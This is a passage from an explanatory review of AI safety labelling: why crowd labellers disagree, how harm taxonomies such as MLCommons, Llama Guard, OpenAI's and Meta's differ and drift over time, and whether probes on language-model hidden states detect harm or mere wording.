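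Three patterns stood out in which labellers flagged examples that experts had labelled safe. Some labellers flagged conversations in which the user said something harmful and the chatbot replied harmlessly. Oesterling and colleagues count this as a misread task, because labellers were supposed to judge only the reply. Other labellers flagged replies that changed the subject when the user said something objectionable, because they took failing to object as acceptance. The third pattern was flagging the chatbot's follow-up questions about a harmful topic, which could encourage the user to continue. Oesterling and colleagues attribute the last two patterns to an unclear policy, which did not specify whether deflecting is good enough or whether a chatbot may ask follow-up questions.

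The evidence that labellers misread the task is weaker than it looks. Their screen highlighted the chatbot's last reply, but Aroyo and colleagues, who built the dataset, describe the questions as asking whether "the conversation" contained problems such as harmful content or bias. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses the larger DICES set, includes a question that refers to the "last chatbot response", although its makers may have reworded it. If the smaller set's questions did say "conversation", labellers who judged the whole exchange were following an unclear instruction. Some labellers may also have been careless. Oesterling and colleagues included the 19 whom Aroyo's team had rejected for poor work, and a person who marks everything unsafe will appear to blame chatbots for what users say.

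The comparison also covers only labellers who were too strict by the experts' standard, because it looks for conditions that labellers had and the experts lacked. The crowd's majority was far more often too lenient, as the previous section described. Those cases might have other causes, such as labellers missing a veiled insult.

### Differences between groups

To look for differences in values, Oesterling and colleagues inferred a model from each demographic group's majority labels and compared the groups. In one conversation, a user claims that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall. The chatbot talks warmly about the wonders of nature and asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call the reply unsafe, while older labellers were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggests tea for a cough. Labellers with college degrees flagged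 this as possible medical advice, but those with a high school education or less did not.

Both examples suggest that groups differ over how a chatbot should handle dubious claims. But the condition that picked out the tea conversation combined four concepts, including "manipulative or coordinated misinformation" and a refusal to answer. The difference in labels is real, but the inferred condition doesn't explain it very well, because neither of these concepts obviously describes recommending tea.

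Oesterling and colleagues measure how far a group's own conditions account for its disagreements with another group. For groups A and B, they take the conversations that A called unsafe and B called safe, and count those where one of A's unique conditions applies and none of the shared ones does:

$$\text{URC}(A,B) = \frac{\text{flagged by A only, and covered only by A's unique conditions}}{\text{flagged by A only}}$$

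If A alone flagged 40 conversations and its unique conditions covered 30 of them, its unique rule contribution (URC) would be 0.75. Oesterling and colleagues conclude from their URC scores that the unique conditions apply mainly where groups disagree. The formula can't show this, because it ignores the other conversations. Suppose A's unique conditions also applied to 230 of the remaining 310. They would cover about three-quarters of the conversations whether the groups disagreed or not, and the URC would still be 0.75. A convincing test would compare the rates for the two sets of conversations with each other and with rates for random groups of the same size, since majority votes in any two groups of about 25 people will differ on some items by chance.

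Oesterling and colleagues also found that most groups had conditions covering conversations that the group flagged but the overall majority did not. They suggest adding such conditions from under-represented groups to the majority's model, so that it flags whatever any group considers harmful. Because conditions can only mark texts as unsafe, adding them always makes the policy stricter. This would not help a community that wanted its reclaimed slurs left alone.

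### Unclear rules and different values

Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that an unclear rule is often difficult to separate from a difference in values. They mention a principle in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models that favours responses encouraging "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The wording is vague, but anyone who made it precise would have to choose between competing ideas of freedom and equality.

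A rewriting experiment shows how clarifying a rule can introduce such a choice. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from Claude's constitution and asked five language models whether chatbot responses complied with each. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented on more than half of the responses. They then had another model reword some of the rules until a single judge model gave consistent answers across twelve ways of reading a law, such as sticking to the literal text or following its purpose. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 if all twelve readings give the same answer and 1 if they split evenly.

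One original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The revised version required them not to "promote or condone" these things, and average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the seven people who checked the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. But a neutral account of how medieval torture devices worked satisfies the new rule and arguably breaks the old one. The revision reduced the disagreement by no longer requiring responses to speak out against these practices, and people could reasonably object to that on moral grounds.

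Röttger and colleagues note that whoever writes labelling guidelines has to decide which belief the guidelines will encode. In their experiment, labellers given only a short definition of hate speech disagreed as much as those giving their own opinion, probably because they filled the gaps in the definition with their own views. If so, a vague rule leaves room for disagreement and people's values determine which side they take, so both contribute to the disagreement.

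Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, make a similar point, based on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They list five sources of problems instead of three. These include error, where a labeller didn't follow the instructions; ambiguity, where the instructions don't settle the answer; and subjectivity, where the answer depends on personal values or beliefs. For both ambiguity and subjectivity, they recommend improving the instructions and refining the set of labels.

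Their other two sources do not fit the three-way split. One is identity, where the labeller is the wrong kind of labeller for the task, as when an AI model supplies what should be human preferences. The other is impossibility, where the item lacks the information needed to label it. If a decision about a reclaimed slur depends on who wrote the post, and the post doesn't identify its author, then training labellers, rewriting the rules or debating values will not supply that information.

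Misread tasks should be easier to isolate. Harvey and colleagues discuss asking the same person to label the same item again later. Careless slips should change between sessions, while a settled opinion should stay the same. Researchers rarely do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a major language-processing archive report it. Repeat labelling would also miss some misread tasks, because someone who wrongly thinks the job is to judge the user's message will make the same mistake both times.

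The words labellers highlight may also help show why they disagree. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset in which three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their choice. Labellers disagreed on 950 test posts, and on 405 of these they were split only between "hateful" and "offensive". For these 405 posts, Muhumuza and colleagues compared the highlights of pairs who had chosen different labels, dividing the number of words both people highlighted by the number highlighted by at least one of them. If one person highlights four words and another highlights five, with three in common, the overlap is 3/6, or 0.5.

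The overlap in highlighted words was above 0.5 for 58% of the pairs, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. On average, the overlap was about as high between people who disagreed as between people who agreed. This makes it unlikely that most of the disputes came from skimming, and Muhumuza and colleagues take it as a sign that labellers set different thresholds for hate. But some labellers may still have misread the content. Two people watching the video about Udaiya Chamar might both highlight "chamar", one reading it as an insult and the other as a man's name. The overlap also doesn't show whether labellers disagreed because of their values or because the rules were unclear, since a labeller's threshold could come from either.

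Other attempts to sort disagreements by cause have had mixed results. The survey *Beyond Consensus* cites a study of offensive language that divided the causes into sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and found subjectivity the most common. *ToxiREX* (2026), which presents a dataset about toxic comments in context, reports that it was often difficult to assign a cause to its own labellers' disagreements, because a disagreement on one question could follow from a disagreement on another.

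### Discretion in applying principles

Judges face a similar problem when the law doesn't settle a case. Legal theorists call their freedom to decide discretion, and *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to people who choose the better of two chatbot responses. The paper draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that principles, unlike all-or-nothing rules, have to be weighed against each other. For example, "take an aspirin" may be the more helpful reply to a headache, while "see a doctor" better follows the principle of referring people to experts.

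Buyl and colleagues sort pairs of responses into three cases by checking which response, if either, each principle favours. In a consensus, at least one principle favours one response and none favours the other. In a conflict, principles favour different responses. Under indifference, no principle favours either response. A labeller needs discretion only under conflict or indifference. Buyl and colleagues call a choice that goes against a consensus arbitrary.

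One study used GPT-4o to judge which response each of 21 principles favoured in two public datasets of human preferences. The principles conflicted in only 15–20% of pairs. When there was a consensus among the principles, human labellers went against it 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% of the time in one from Peking University. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that going against a consensus is better described as misreading or ignoring the principles.

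Neither description seems fair to the labellers. Buyl and colleagues took the 21 principles from a separate project because neither dataset came with a complete list of its own, and Anthropic had largely told its labellers to use their own intuitions. The labellers can't have misread principles they were never given. The figures also depend on how GPT-4o interpreted each principle. When GPT-4o chose between responses, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, compared with 9.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Anthropic's dataset. Buyl and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's low figure to its agreement with its own earlier judgments. Some of the "arbitrary" human choices may be cases where a person and GPT-4o interpreted a principle differently.

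The idea of discretion is still useful because it separates whether the written policy settles a case from what the labeller relied on if it doesn't. The three-way split combines these questions, and a label alone isn't enough to answer either. Razeghi recommends recording why one principle overrode another, much as judges write opinions. That would make choices easier to review, although a labeller's stated reason may not be the real one.

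## How policy categories differ between organisations and change over time

Labellers with detailed guidelines can agree closely, as Röttger and colleagues showed for hate speech, but only on how to apply one organisation's rule. Another organisation may put the same text in a different category or in none, and either may later change its rule. A claim that a model's internals follow a policy category should therefore specify whose policy it refers to and the date of that policy.

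### Financial advice and elections in five taxonomies

Five taxonomies differ widely in how they treat financial advice and election material. MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, sorts harmful chatbot responses into 12 hazards (*AILuminate*, 2025). Llama Guard 3 has 14 categories (Meta, *Llama Guard 3*). Meta's Community Standards cover what people post on Facebook and Instagram, and OpenAI's usage policies cover what its customers may do with its models. The fifth taxonomy, from the research paper *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026), has 15 categories and 57 subcategories. It combines safety standards with OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies, keeping the categories that recurred and merging near-duplicates.

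| Taxonomy | Financial advice | Election material |
|---|---|---|
| *AILuminate* | Specialized Advice: unacceptable without a disclaimer | Also Specialized Advice: voting information is unacceptable without a disclaimer |
| Llama Guard 3 | Specialized Advice: banned, with no exception for disclaimers | Elections: bans incorrect information about voting |
| Meta's Community Standards, 2025 | No category for ordinary advice; scams come under fraud | Misinformation: bans false information about how to vote |
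| OpenAI's usage policies, October 2025 | Covered if giving the advice requires a licence | Bans election interference and political campaigning |
| HarmProfile | High-Stakes Advice: specific recommendations without caveats | Political & Civic: election interference and political campaigning |

The first two rows contain similar rules that can classify the same response differently. Suppose a user asks when the polls close, and a chatbot correctly answers "8 p.m." and adds nothing. The response breaks the MLCommons rule because it has no disclaimer, but it is fine under Llama Guard 3's rule because it is true. If the chatbot instead wrongly answers "10 p.m." and suggests checking with the election office, the response fails under Llama Guard 3 but passes under MLCommons, which tells labellers to ignore accuracy for this category. A probe would therefore have to detect missing disclaimers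 if it were trained on MLCommons labels, and false statements if it were trained on Llama Guard 3 labels.

Some differences reflect what each organisation regulates. A platform has little reason to ban the opinions about shares that its users post, whereas a chatbot's users may take its answer for expert advice. Other differences come from how the material is grouped. Ma and colleagues put investment scams under fraud, money laundering under illicit activity and bad investment advice under a third category, while MLCommons puts both scams and money laundering under nonviolent crimes.

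Lists of policy categories classify defamation differently. MLCommons treats it as a separate hazard, while Ma and colleagues group it with harassment. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) combines it with disinformation but has a separate category for elections, so a false claim about a polling station could fit either category.

Mapping one list of categories to another can lose a lot of detail. *AnswerCarefully* (2025), a Japanese safety dataset, uses categories from an earlier dataset, Do-Not-Answer, and matches them to the MLCommons hazards. "Assisting illegal activities" corresponds to five hazards, including violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons, while the category for people treating a chatbot as human has no match.

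MLCommons avoids some of these problems by not asking its labellers to choose a category for each response. Each test prompt has a hazard category, but a response counts as unacceptable if it breaks any of the 12 rules. A response to a prompt about fraud might be unacceptable only because it reveals someone's bank details. Labelling that response with the prompt's category would put a privacy violation under nonviolent crimes.

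Mismatched taxonomies also make classifiers hard to compare. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) tested Meta's first guard model and several rival tools on datasets with different categories. For tools that score each category separately, one of their methods uses the highest score as the overall "unsafe" score. A post that scores 0.2 for hate and 0.9 for violence gets 0.9, whether or not violence was the right category.

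Another method tests one category at a time and drops the items that belong to other harmful categories, so a hate classifier only has to tell hateful posts from harmless ones. Inan and colleagues warn that this can produce optimistic results, because posts that are harmful but not hateful may be the hardest to classify. They also point out that two policies with perfectly aligned categories could still set different thresholds for what they allow.

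### Llama Guard's move to the MLCommons list

Inan and colleagues wrote the first Llama Guard taxonomy, which had six categories, as a sample because no standard existed. Later versions of Llama Guard used the MLCommons list instead.

| Version | Date | Categories | Main changes to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | 6 | Violence and hate share a category; no category for advice or elections |
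| Llama Guard 2 | April 2024 | 11 | Hate becomes separate; advice, privacy and intellectual property are new |
| Llama Guard 3 | July 2024 | 14 | Defamation, elections and code interpreter abuse are new |
| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | 14 | Same subjects as Llama Guard 3 |

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes a draft list of 13 hazards that MLCommons published in April 2024. The draft benchmark tested only seven of them and left the rest, including elections, defamation and specialized advice, for later. Llama Guard 2, which the hosting page *meta-llama/Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B* (2024) dates to the same month, had no category for elections or defamation, but Llama Guard 3 added both. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page describes its list as the 13 MLCommons hazards plus a category for attacks on code interpreters, the tools that let a model run code.

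MLCommons then moved elections into Specialized Advice in version 1.0, which left 12 hazards on its list. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) covered the launch that December, and the list still had 12 hazards in June 2026. Llama Guard 4 kept elections as a separate category, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page and NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b* page. NVIDIA describes the taxonomy as based on the MLCommons one, which is true of the 2024 draft but not quite of the finished standard.

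The wording of the rules changed as well. Under the first Llama Guard's rule on self-harm, if a person expressed an intent to hurt themselves, any response without links to health resources was a violation, "even if entirely supportive". The Llama Guard 2 rule, on Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page for that model, bans content that "enables, encourages, or excuses" self-harm. A supportive response without those links broke the first rule but doesn't break the second. The second rule also mentions disordered eating, which the first did not.

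The first version's hate rule listed statements that "contain slurs". The next version removed the mention of slurs, added caste to the protected characteristics and banned content that perpetuates negative stereotypes. On a literal reading, the first rule might prohibit the video about Udaiya Chamar, but the later one would not.

Even a single version of a model can have more than one published rule for the same category. The hate rule that Chance and Chang quote for Llama Guard 3 differs from the one on Meta's developer page, which mentions hateful content and negative stereotypes. Someone who checks the model's classifications against "Meta's definition" has to choose between them.

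### Revisions at OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI publishes two lists that researchers sometimes treat as one. Its usage policies are rules for customers, while its moderation categories are the labels returned by its free classifier, the Moderation API.

OpenAI's 2023 usage policies banned offering tailored financial advice unless a qualified person reviewed it, with separate lines for legal and medical matters. In January 2024 OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept a ban on developing weapons. The October 2025 version bans "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional, and no longer mentions finance in that line. Some users thought ChatGPT would stop discussing health and law, but OpenAI replied that the model's behaviour had not changed, so the new text was poor evidence of how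 the model would behave.

OpenAI's moderation list grew during the same period. It had seven categories in 2022, covering hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Inan and colleagues counted 11 at the end of 2023, including harassment. In September 2024 OpenAI added two for illicit activity, making 13. None of them covers elections or financial advice, so text can break OpenAI's usage policies without matching any moderation category.

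Meta rewrote its hate speech policy on 7 January 2025 and renamed it *Hateful conduct*. The policy bans insults about mental characteristics, including mental illness, when they target people for a protected characteristic. The rewrite added an exception for "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation". Meta justified the exception by citing political and religious debate and casual uses of words like "weird". The rewrite also deleted some examples of banned content, including descriptions of women as household objects.

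Meta changed its enforcement on the same day. Its automated systems would look for illegal content and severe violations, while Meta would act on less severe violations only after someone reported them. Some banned posts would therefore stay up because nobody had reported them. In their survey of hate speech datasets, Wang and colleagues cite changes to Meta's and X's rules on transphobic content as evidence that written guidelines are not a stable reference point.

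### Four kinds of policy drift

Policy drift is any change over time in the list, definition or application of policy categories. Its effect on labels depends on what changed:

- A new category can ban material that no earlier rule covered. When Llama Guard 3 gained an elections category, a false polling date became a violation in its own right.
- A moved boundary changes what an existing category covers, as when supportive responses without helpline links stopped breaking Llama Guard's self-harm rule.
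- An altered exception leaves the main rule in place but changes who or what escapes it. Meta's exception for allegations of mental illness is an example.
- Different enforcement of the same text changes what happens to a post without changing whether it breaks the rule, as when Meta began waiting for reports of less severe violations.

These kinds can be hard for outsiders to tell apart. When Meta removed the Kenyan insult from its list of slurs, the wording of its public ban on slurs stayed the same, so an outsider would have seen only a change in enforcement.

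A policy can add categories without becoming stricter. Llama Guard 2 separated hate from violence, which the first version had combined. A post that urges an attack on a religious group would be unsafe under either version, and only the name of the category would differ. The change hardly matters for deciding whether to block the post, but it matters a great deal to someone looking for a "hate" direction in a model.

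An example shows how drift affects a classifier's scores. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 items broke the old rule. A revision allows 60 of those and bans 30 others, so 170 items break the new rule. A classifier that applied the old rule perfectly still flags the original 200:

| | Breaks the new rule | Allowed by the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 770 |

The old classifier is right about 140 + 770 = 910 of the 1,000 items, so its accuracy is 91%. Its precision, the share of flagged items that break the revised rule, is 140/200, or 70%. Its recall, the share of rule-breaking items that it flags, is 140/170, or about 82%. Accuracy is high because most items are harmless under both rules, and a classifier that flagged nothing would be 83% accurate. The old classifier is wrong on all 90 items that the revision affected.

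Precision and recall also help identify the kind of drift. If the revision had only allowed the 60 items, as a new exception might, precision would be 70% and recall 100%. If it had only banned the 30, as a new category might, precision would be 100% and recall about 87%. Moving a boundary can reduce both.

Drift in enforcement is harder to detect because it can make the labels wrong. Suppose the new rule bans 170 posts but nobody reports 50 of them, so the platform removes only 120. Researchers who treat removal as the label would count the other 50 as harmless. A classifier that followed the written rule perfectly would then appear to produce 50 false positives, and its measured precision would be about 71%.

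### Old rules in research datasets

A company can replace its policy while datasets built from the old one remain in use. Wang and colleagues surveyed 135 hate speech datasets and found that the builders of 71 had adopted an earlier definition, those of 41 stated their own, and those of 23 reported none. The survey also describes seven datasets with millions of entries each. For six of them, the builders collected every comment from a platform along with its moderation decision, so the labels reflect both the platform's rules and how they were enforced at the time.

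CatQA is a 2024 set of 550 harmful questions that researchers have used to look for category directions inside models. Its builders based its 11 categories, each with five subcategories, on the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. One category, "tailored financial advice", closely matches a line in OpenAI's 2023 policy. CatQA keeps that name, although OpenAI's October 2025 rule on licensed advice no longer mentions finance. A model that represents the current rule perfectly could therefore appear to get this category wrong.

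The 14 categories in BeaverTails (2023) seem to come from earlier research on harmful output rather than from any one company's policy. They include "controversial topics, politics" and "non-violent unethical behavior", which are much broader than most bans. The labels may be useful for studying harm, but they are not all policy categories in the strict sense, because some may carry no consequence at any organisation.

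Both a company's category list and its classifier can influence a dataset. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) took ten categories from OpenAI's moderation list for *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*. They had an uncensored model write 2,500 answers to harmful questions and kept the 1,357 that OpenAI's Moderation API flagged. Two people then checked 400 of these and agreed, after discussion, that all were harmful.

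The check supports the labels on the items that Chu and colleagues kept but gives no evidence about the 1,143 they discarded, some of which may have been harmful in ways that the API missed. The ten categories also leave out OpenAI's two illicit-activity labels, which date from 2024. Chu and colleagues describe their data as violating OpenAI's usage policy, but they selected it with the moderation list, which covers less than the policy.

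Ma and colleagues also relied on existing classifiers, though less directly. They asked models to write test cases for a classifier in each subcategory, and for election interference that classifier was Llama Guard 3. Its election rule covers only incorrect information, while the definition in HarmProfile also includes intimidating voters. The older rule does not seem to have narrowed the data much, since about a sixth of the election items in their topic analysis concern voter intimidation.

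Papers sometimes present an older list of categories as a newer one. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) combines the 12 MLCommons hazards into seven categories so that each has enough training examples. It leaves out elections on the grounds that they belong to an unstable thirteenth hazard, "S13", outside version 1.0 of the MLCommons list. But version 1.0 includes electoral advice under Specialized Advice. The paper's codes for advice, self-harm and elections match those on Meta's Llama Guard 3 page, so the confusion probably comes from treating Meta's list as the MLCommons one.

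Some category names from the first Llama Guard (2023) also persist elsewhere, although Meta dropped them in 2024. The page for NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*, a guard model built on Llama 3.1, lists "Guns and Illegal Weapons", "Controlled/Regulated Substances" and "Criminal Planning/Confessions", which are close to three of the original six categories.

### Standard and local taxonomies

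The main argument for a standard taxonomy is that it makes results comparable. If one developer counts every piece of financial advice as a failure and another accepts advice with a disclaimer, readers can't tell from the failure rates whose model is safer. Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason for adopting the MLCommons hazards in *SalamahBench*, their benchmark for Arabic models. They add that inconsistent taxonomies make studies hard to reproduce and safety measures hard to evaluate.

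MLCommons presents its standard as a minimum that developers can exceed, although they can leave out sexual content or specialized advice if those hazards don't matter for their product. A shared standard also gives labellers in different places the same instructions, including how to handle fiction, education and ambiguous cases.

Sharing category names doesn't guarantee shared definitions. Abdelnasser and colleagues define Specialized Advice as harmful or unqualified advice in areas such as medicine, law or finance, and don't mention elections. Their hate category covers incitement and discrimination, whereas the MLCommons rule refers to demeaning or dehumanising people. Two benchmarks can therefore both follow "the MLCommons taxonomy" and still label the same response differently.

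Wang and colleagues argue for local taxonomies, whereas an earlier survey of hate speech datasets called for shared frameworks. In their view, any definition of hate speech emphasises some kinds of hate and overlooks others. For example, a definition that focuses on slurs will miss an antisemitic conspiracy theory told in coded language. They recommend choosing a definition to suit its purpose and documenting the judgments behind it.

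The same image can be labelled safe under one policy and unsafe under another. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applied five policies to the same 62 pairs of images to test whether classifiers could adapt to a changed rule. The share of images labelled unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest, which banned pictures of people kissing. This range exaggerates how much mainstream policies differ, because Piao and colleagues deliberately made the policies at both ends counterintuitive.

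A shared standard seems most justified for comparing models, and local rules for deciding what happens to a particular community's posts. Dataset builders could serve both purposes by storing the full text and date of the rule with every label, along with each labeller's answer. When a rule is revised, they could then relabel the items that the new wording might affect. In the example of 1,000 items, they would need to find the 90 whose verdict changed, most of which would probably be borderline.

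## Whether a probe detects harm or wording

A policy category passes the first test of correspondence if a probe can read it from a model's hidden states. Researchers have mostly tried the easier task of separating harmful prompts of all kinds from harmless ones. Many of their probes are right more than 95% of the time. But the harmful and harmless prompts usually come from different datasets written in different styles, so a probe can score well by recognising the style.

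### Training a harm probe

Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained their probes in a typical way. They ran each prompt through Llama 3.1 8B and saved the last token's hidden state from the final layer. The last token is a common choice because its hidden state can draw on the whole prompt. They then trained a small network to predict each prompt's label from its hidden state, without changing Llama. For WildJailbreak, one of their three datasets, they trained on 80% of the prompts and kept 10% for the final test.

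They report F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

On BeaverTails, F1 was about 83% (precision 0.841, recall 0.814). F1 was 84% on AEGIS 2.0, another safety dataset, and 99% on WildJailbreak.

Testing on held-out prompts can show that a probe has not just memorised its training examples, but it cannot expose a shortcut that works throughout the dataset. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that every prompt in AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful instructions, ends in a full stop, while almost none of the ordinary instructions in Alpaca do. A classifier that used only the final punctuation separated the two sets with an AUC above 0.99. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.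 Because the same punctuation difference appears in the training and test prompts, a probe that relied on it would also score well on a held-out test.

A probe can also rely on vocabulary instead of detecting harm. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier that used only counts of words and word pairs reached an AUC of 0.90–0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak datasets.

Small test sets add to the problem. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) describes probes for the same 55 kinds of harm that Shah and colleagues studied. Each probe used ten harmful prompts and ten from Alpaca, split 80–10–10, which leaves about two prompts for the final test.

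### Wang and colleagues' experiments

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied what such probes learn, using instruction-tuned Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters. When they trained and tested a probe on the same pair of datasets, one harmful and one harmless, its accuracy was always above 98%.

They then trained probes on Alpaca and one of two harmful datasets, and tested them on datasets the probes had not seen. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy there is the share that the probe caught. Dolly contains only harmless ones. The ranges cover seven models:

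| Harmful training set | HarmBench prompts caught | AdvBench prompts caught | Dolly prompts correctly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% | 79.2–87.6% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% | 89.0–95.2% |

A badly placed threshold can produce results like these even if a probe ranks prompts well. For example, a probe that flags anything above 0.5 might give every new harmful prompt 0.3 and every new harmless one 0.1. It would flag no harmful prompts, although a threshold of 0.2 would separate the two groups perfectly. But threshold placement cannot fully explain the results here, because six of the seven probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench ones. The probe for the largest Gemma model flagged about 10% of Dolly and none of HarmBench, so it ranked those Dolly prompts above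 every HarmBench prompt.

Sentence form probably explains some of the failure. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench are mostly instructions. A probe trained to separate ForbiddenQuestions from Alpaca could do so partly by distinguishing questions from instructions, and it would then tend to classify AdvBench prompts as harmless.

Wang and colleagues compared the probes with Naive Bayes classifiers, which estimate how likely a text is to be harmful from counts of its words or short word sequences. On the original within-dataset test, the classifiers were 84–100% accurate, and most scored above 95%. High accuracy on that test therefore doesn't show whether a probe detects harm or wording.

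In the third, more direct experiment, GPT-4o replaced the dangerous words in harmful prompts with harmless ones and kept the grammar and length the same, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes that were at least 98.6% accurate on the original prompts were only 8–37% accurate on the new ones. Because the new prompts are all harmless, this means the probes wrongly flagged 63–92% of them as harmful. When Wang and colleagues write of accuracy "dropping" once the harmful meaning is gone, they are describing these false alarms, not a failure to detect harm.

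GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench to remove their characteristic phrasing. Accuracy rose to 83–100%, so removing the phrasing eliminated most of the false alarms. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts too would have helped show whether the probes detected anything else, since probes that relied almost entirely on phrasing would have labeled the paraphrases harmless.

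Single words also caused false positives in the probes. The XSTest prompt set includes 250 harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and the probes flagged 40–80% of them.

The main failures did not depend on the type of classifier, the layer or whether the model had been trained to follow instructions. Even classifiers using hidden states from the first layer, where a model has barely begun to combine the words, were 94–98% accurate within a dataset but only 23–33% accurate on AdvBench.

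### What the models can do when asked

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful. Without training on any of the datasets, the models answered correctly 96.5–100% of the time on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The researchers conclude that the models can recognise harm but that the probes don't use this ability. Asking about the swapped prompts too would have been informative, because a model that judged by phrasing would have raised the same false alarms as the probes.

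The probes' failure may be due more to their training data than to the hidden states. A probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca gets no harmless prompts phrased like AdvBench's, so it isn't trained to ignore the phrasing. The swapped prompts only test what the probe learned from those examples, and a probe trained on better ones might still detect harm.

Wang and colleagues plotted the hidden states in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. The harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites fell in the same clusters. But such a plot can easily miss a smaller variation that separates the two groups, and a probe could still use it.

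### Which later studies control for wording

Several studies from 2026 report good results for probes. They differ in whether they tested on unseen datasets and whether they compared the probe with a classifier that had only the words:

| Study | Unseen datasets | Word-based baseline | Main result for the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | None | None | F1 of 83–99% |
| Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within* | One | None | Average F1 of 86–87% |
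| Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* | Seven | Partial | Average F1 of 85–89% |
| Llorente-Saguer | Three | None | AUC of 0.96–0.98 on unseen harmful prompts |
| Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* | One benchmark | Yes | AUC of 0.67–0.84 on it, against 0.64 for text alone |

Khatri and colleagues tested their probe only on prompts from the datasets they trained it on, so they have not answered Wang and colleagues' objection. Khatri and colleagues conclude that safety information is "linearly separable" in hidden states, but their probe is a six-layer network, which can also separate groups that are not linearly separable. Their 83% on BeaverTails is also hard to interpret because disagreement among labellers limits how high any classifier can score.

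Jiao and colleagues trained probes on seven safety datasets, combining information from all the model's layers. The probes had similar precision and recall on each dataset, while guard models were too strict on some and too lenient on others. They suggest that general-purpose models contain a consistent, universal concept of harm. But because they trained on examples from all seven datasets, the probes could have learned what each dataset's labellers counted as harmful. Better evidence comes from an eighth dataset, of models' written reasoning, where the probes also outperformed guard models, but Jiao and colleagues did not compare them against word counts there.

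Mohammad and Bayazıt trained their probe on one dataset, WildGuardMix, and tested it on that dataset and seven others. The probe tracks how closely a model's hidden state aligns with a harm direction from layer to layer. One baseline used only the embedding layer, which represents words as numbers before the model relates them to each other. Its average F1 was 79–85%, compared with 85–89% for the full method, so information close to the level of individual words was enough for most of the score. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the embedding baseline beat the full method for two of the four models.

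Llorente-Saguer studied twelve small models from four families, more models than the others did. He removed the prompts' final punctuation, fitted a direction to 100 prompts from AdvBench and 100 from Alpaca, and tested it on HarmBench, JailbreakBench and the harmless half of XSTest. The direction separated harmful from harmless prompts in every model, including versions altered to stop them refusing.

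The results were better on XSTest than on Alpaca, although XSTest should have been the hardest of these tests. HarmBench prompts, for example, had an AUC of 0.979 against XSTest and 0.961 against Alpaca. Something besides harm may have made the XSTest prompts easy to recognise. Llorente-Saguer left out XSTest's harmful half, which uses the same alarming words in similar sentences, so the harmful and harmless prompts he compared still came from different sources.

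### A better-controlled test

Tsatsos used both the harmless prompts in XSTest, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and the harmful ones, such as "How can I kill a person?" When he tested a probe on one type of harmless prompt, he kept that type and its harmful counterparts out of the training data. The probe therefore could not succeed by learning that "kill" signals harm, or by memorizing the usual label for that type of prompt.

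Probes for four base models had AUCs of 0.88–0.93. The best text-only classifier, which used counts of short letter sequences, reached 0.73. Prompt length alone was close to chance, with an AUC of 0.51. This is good evidence that the probes detected something that simple counts missed.

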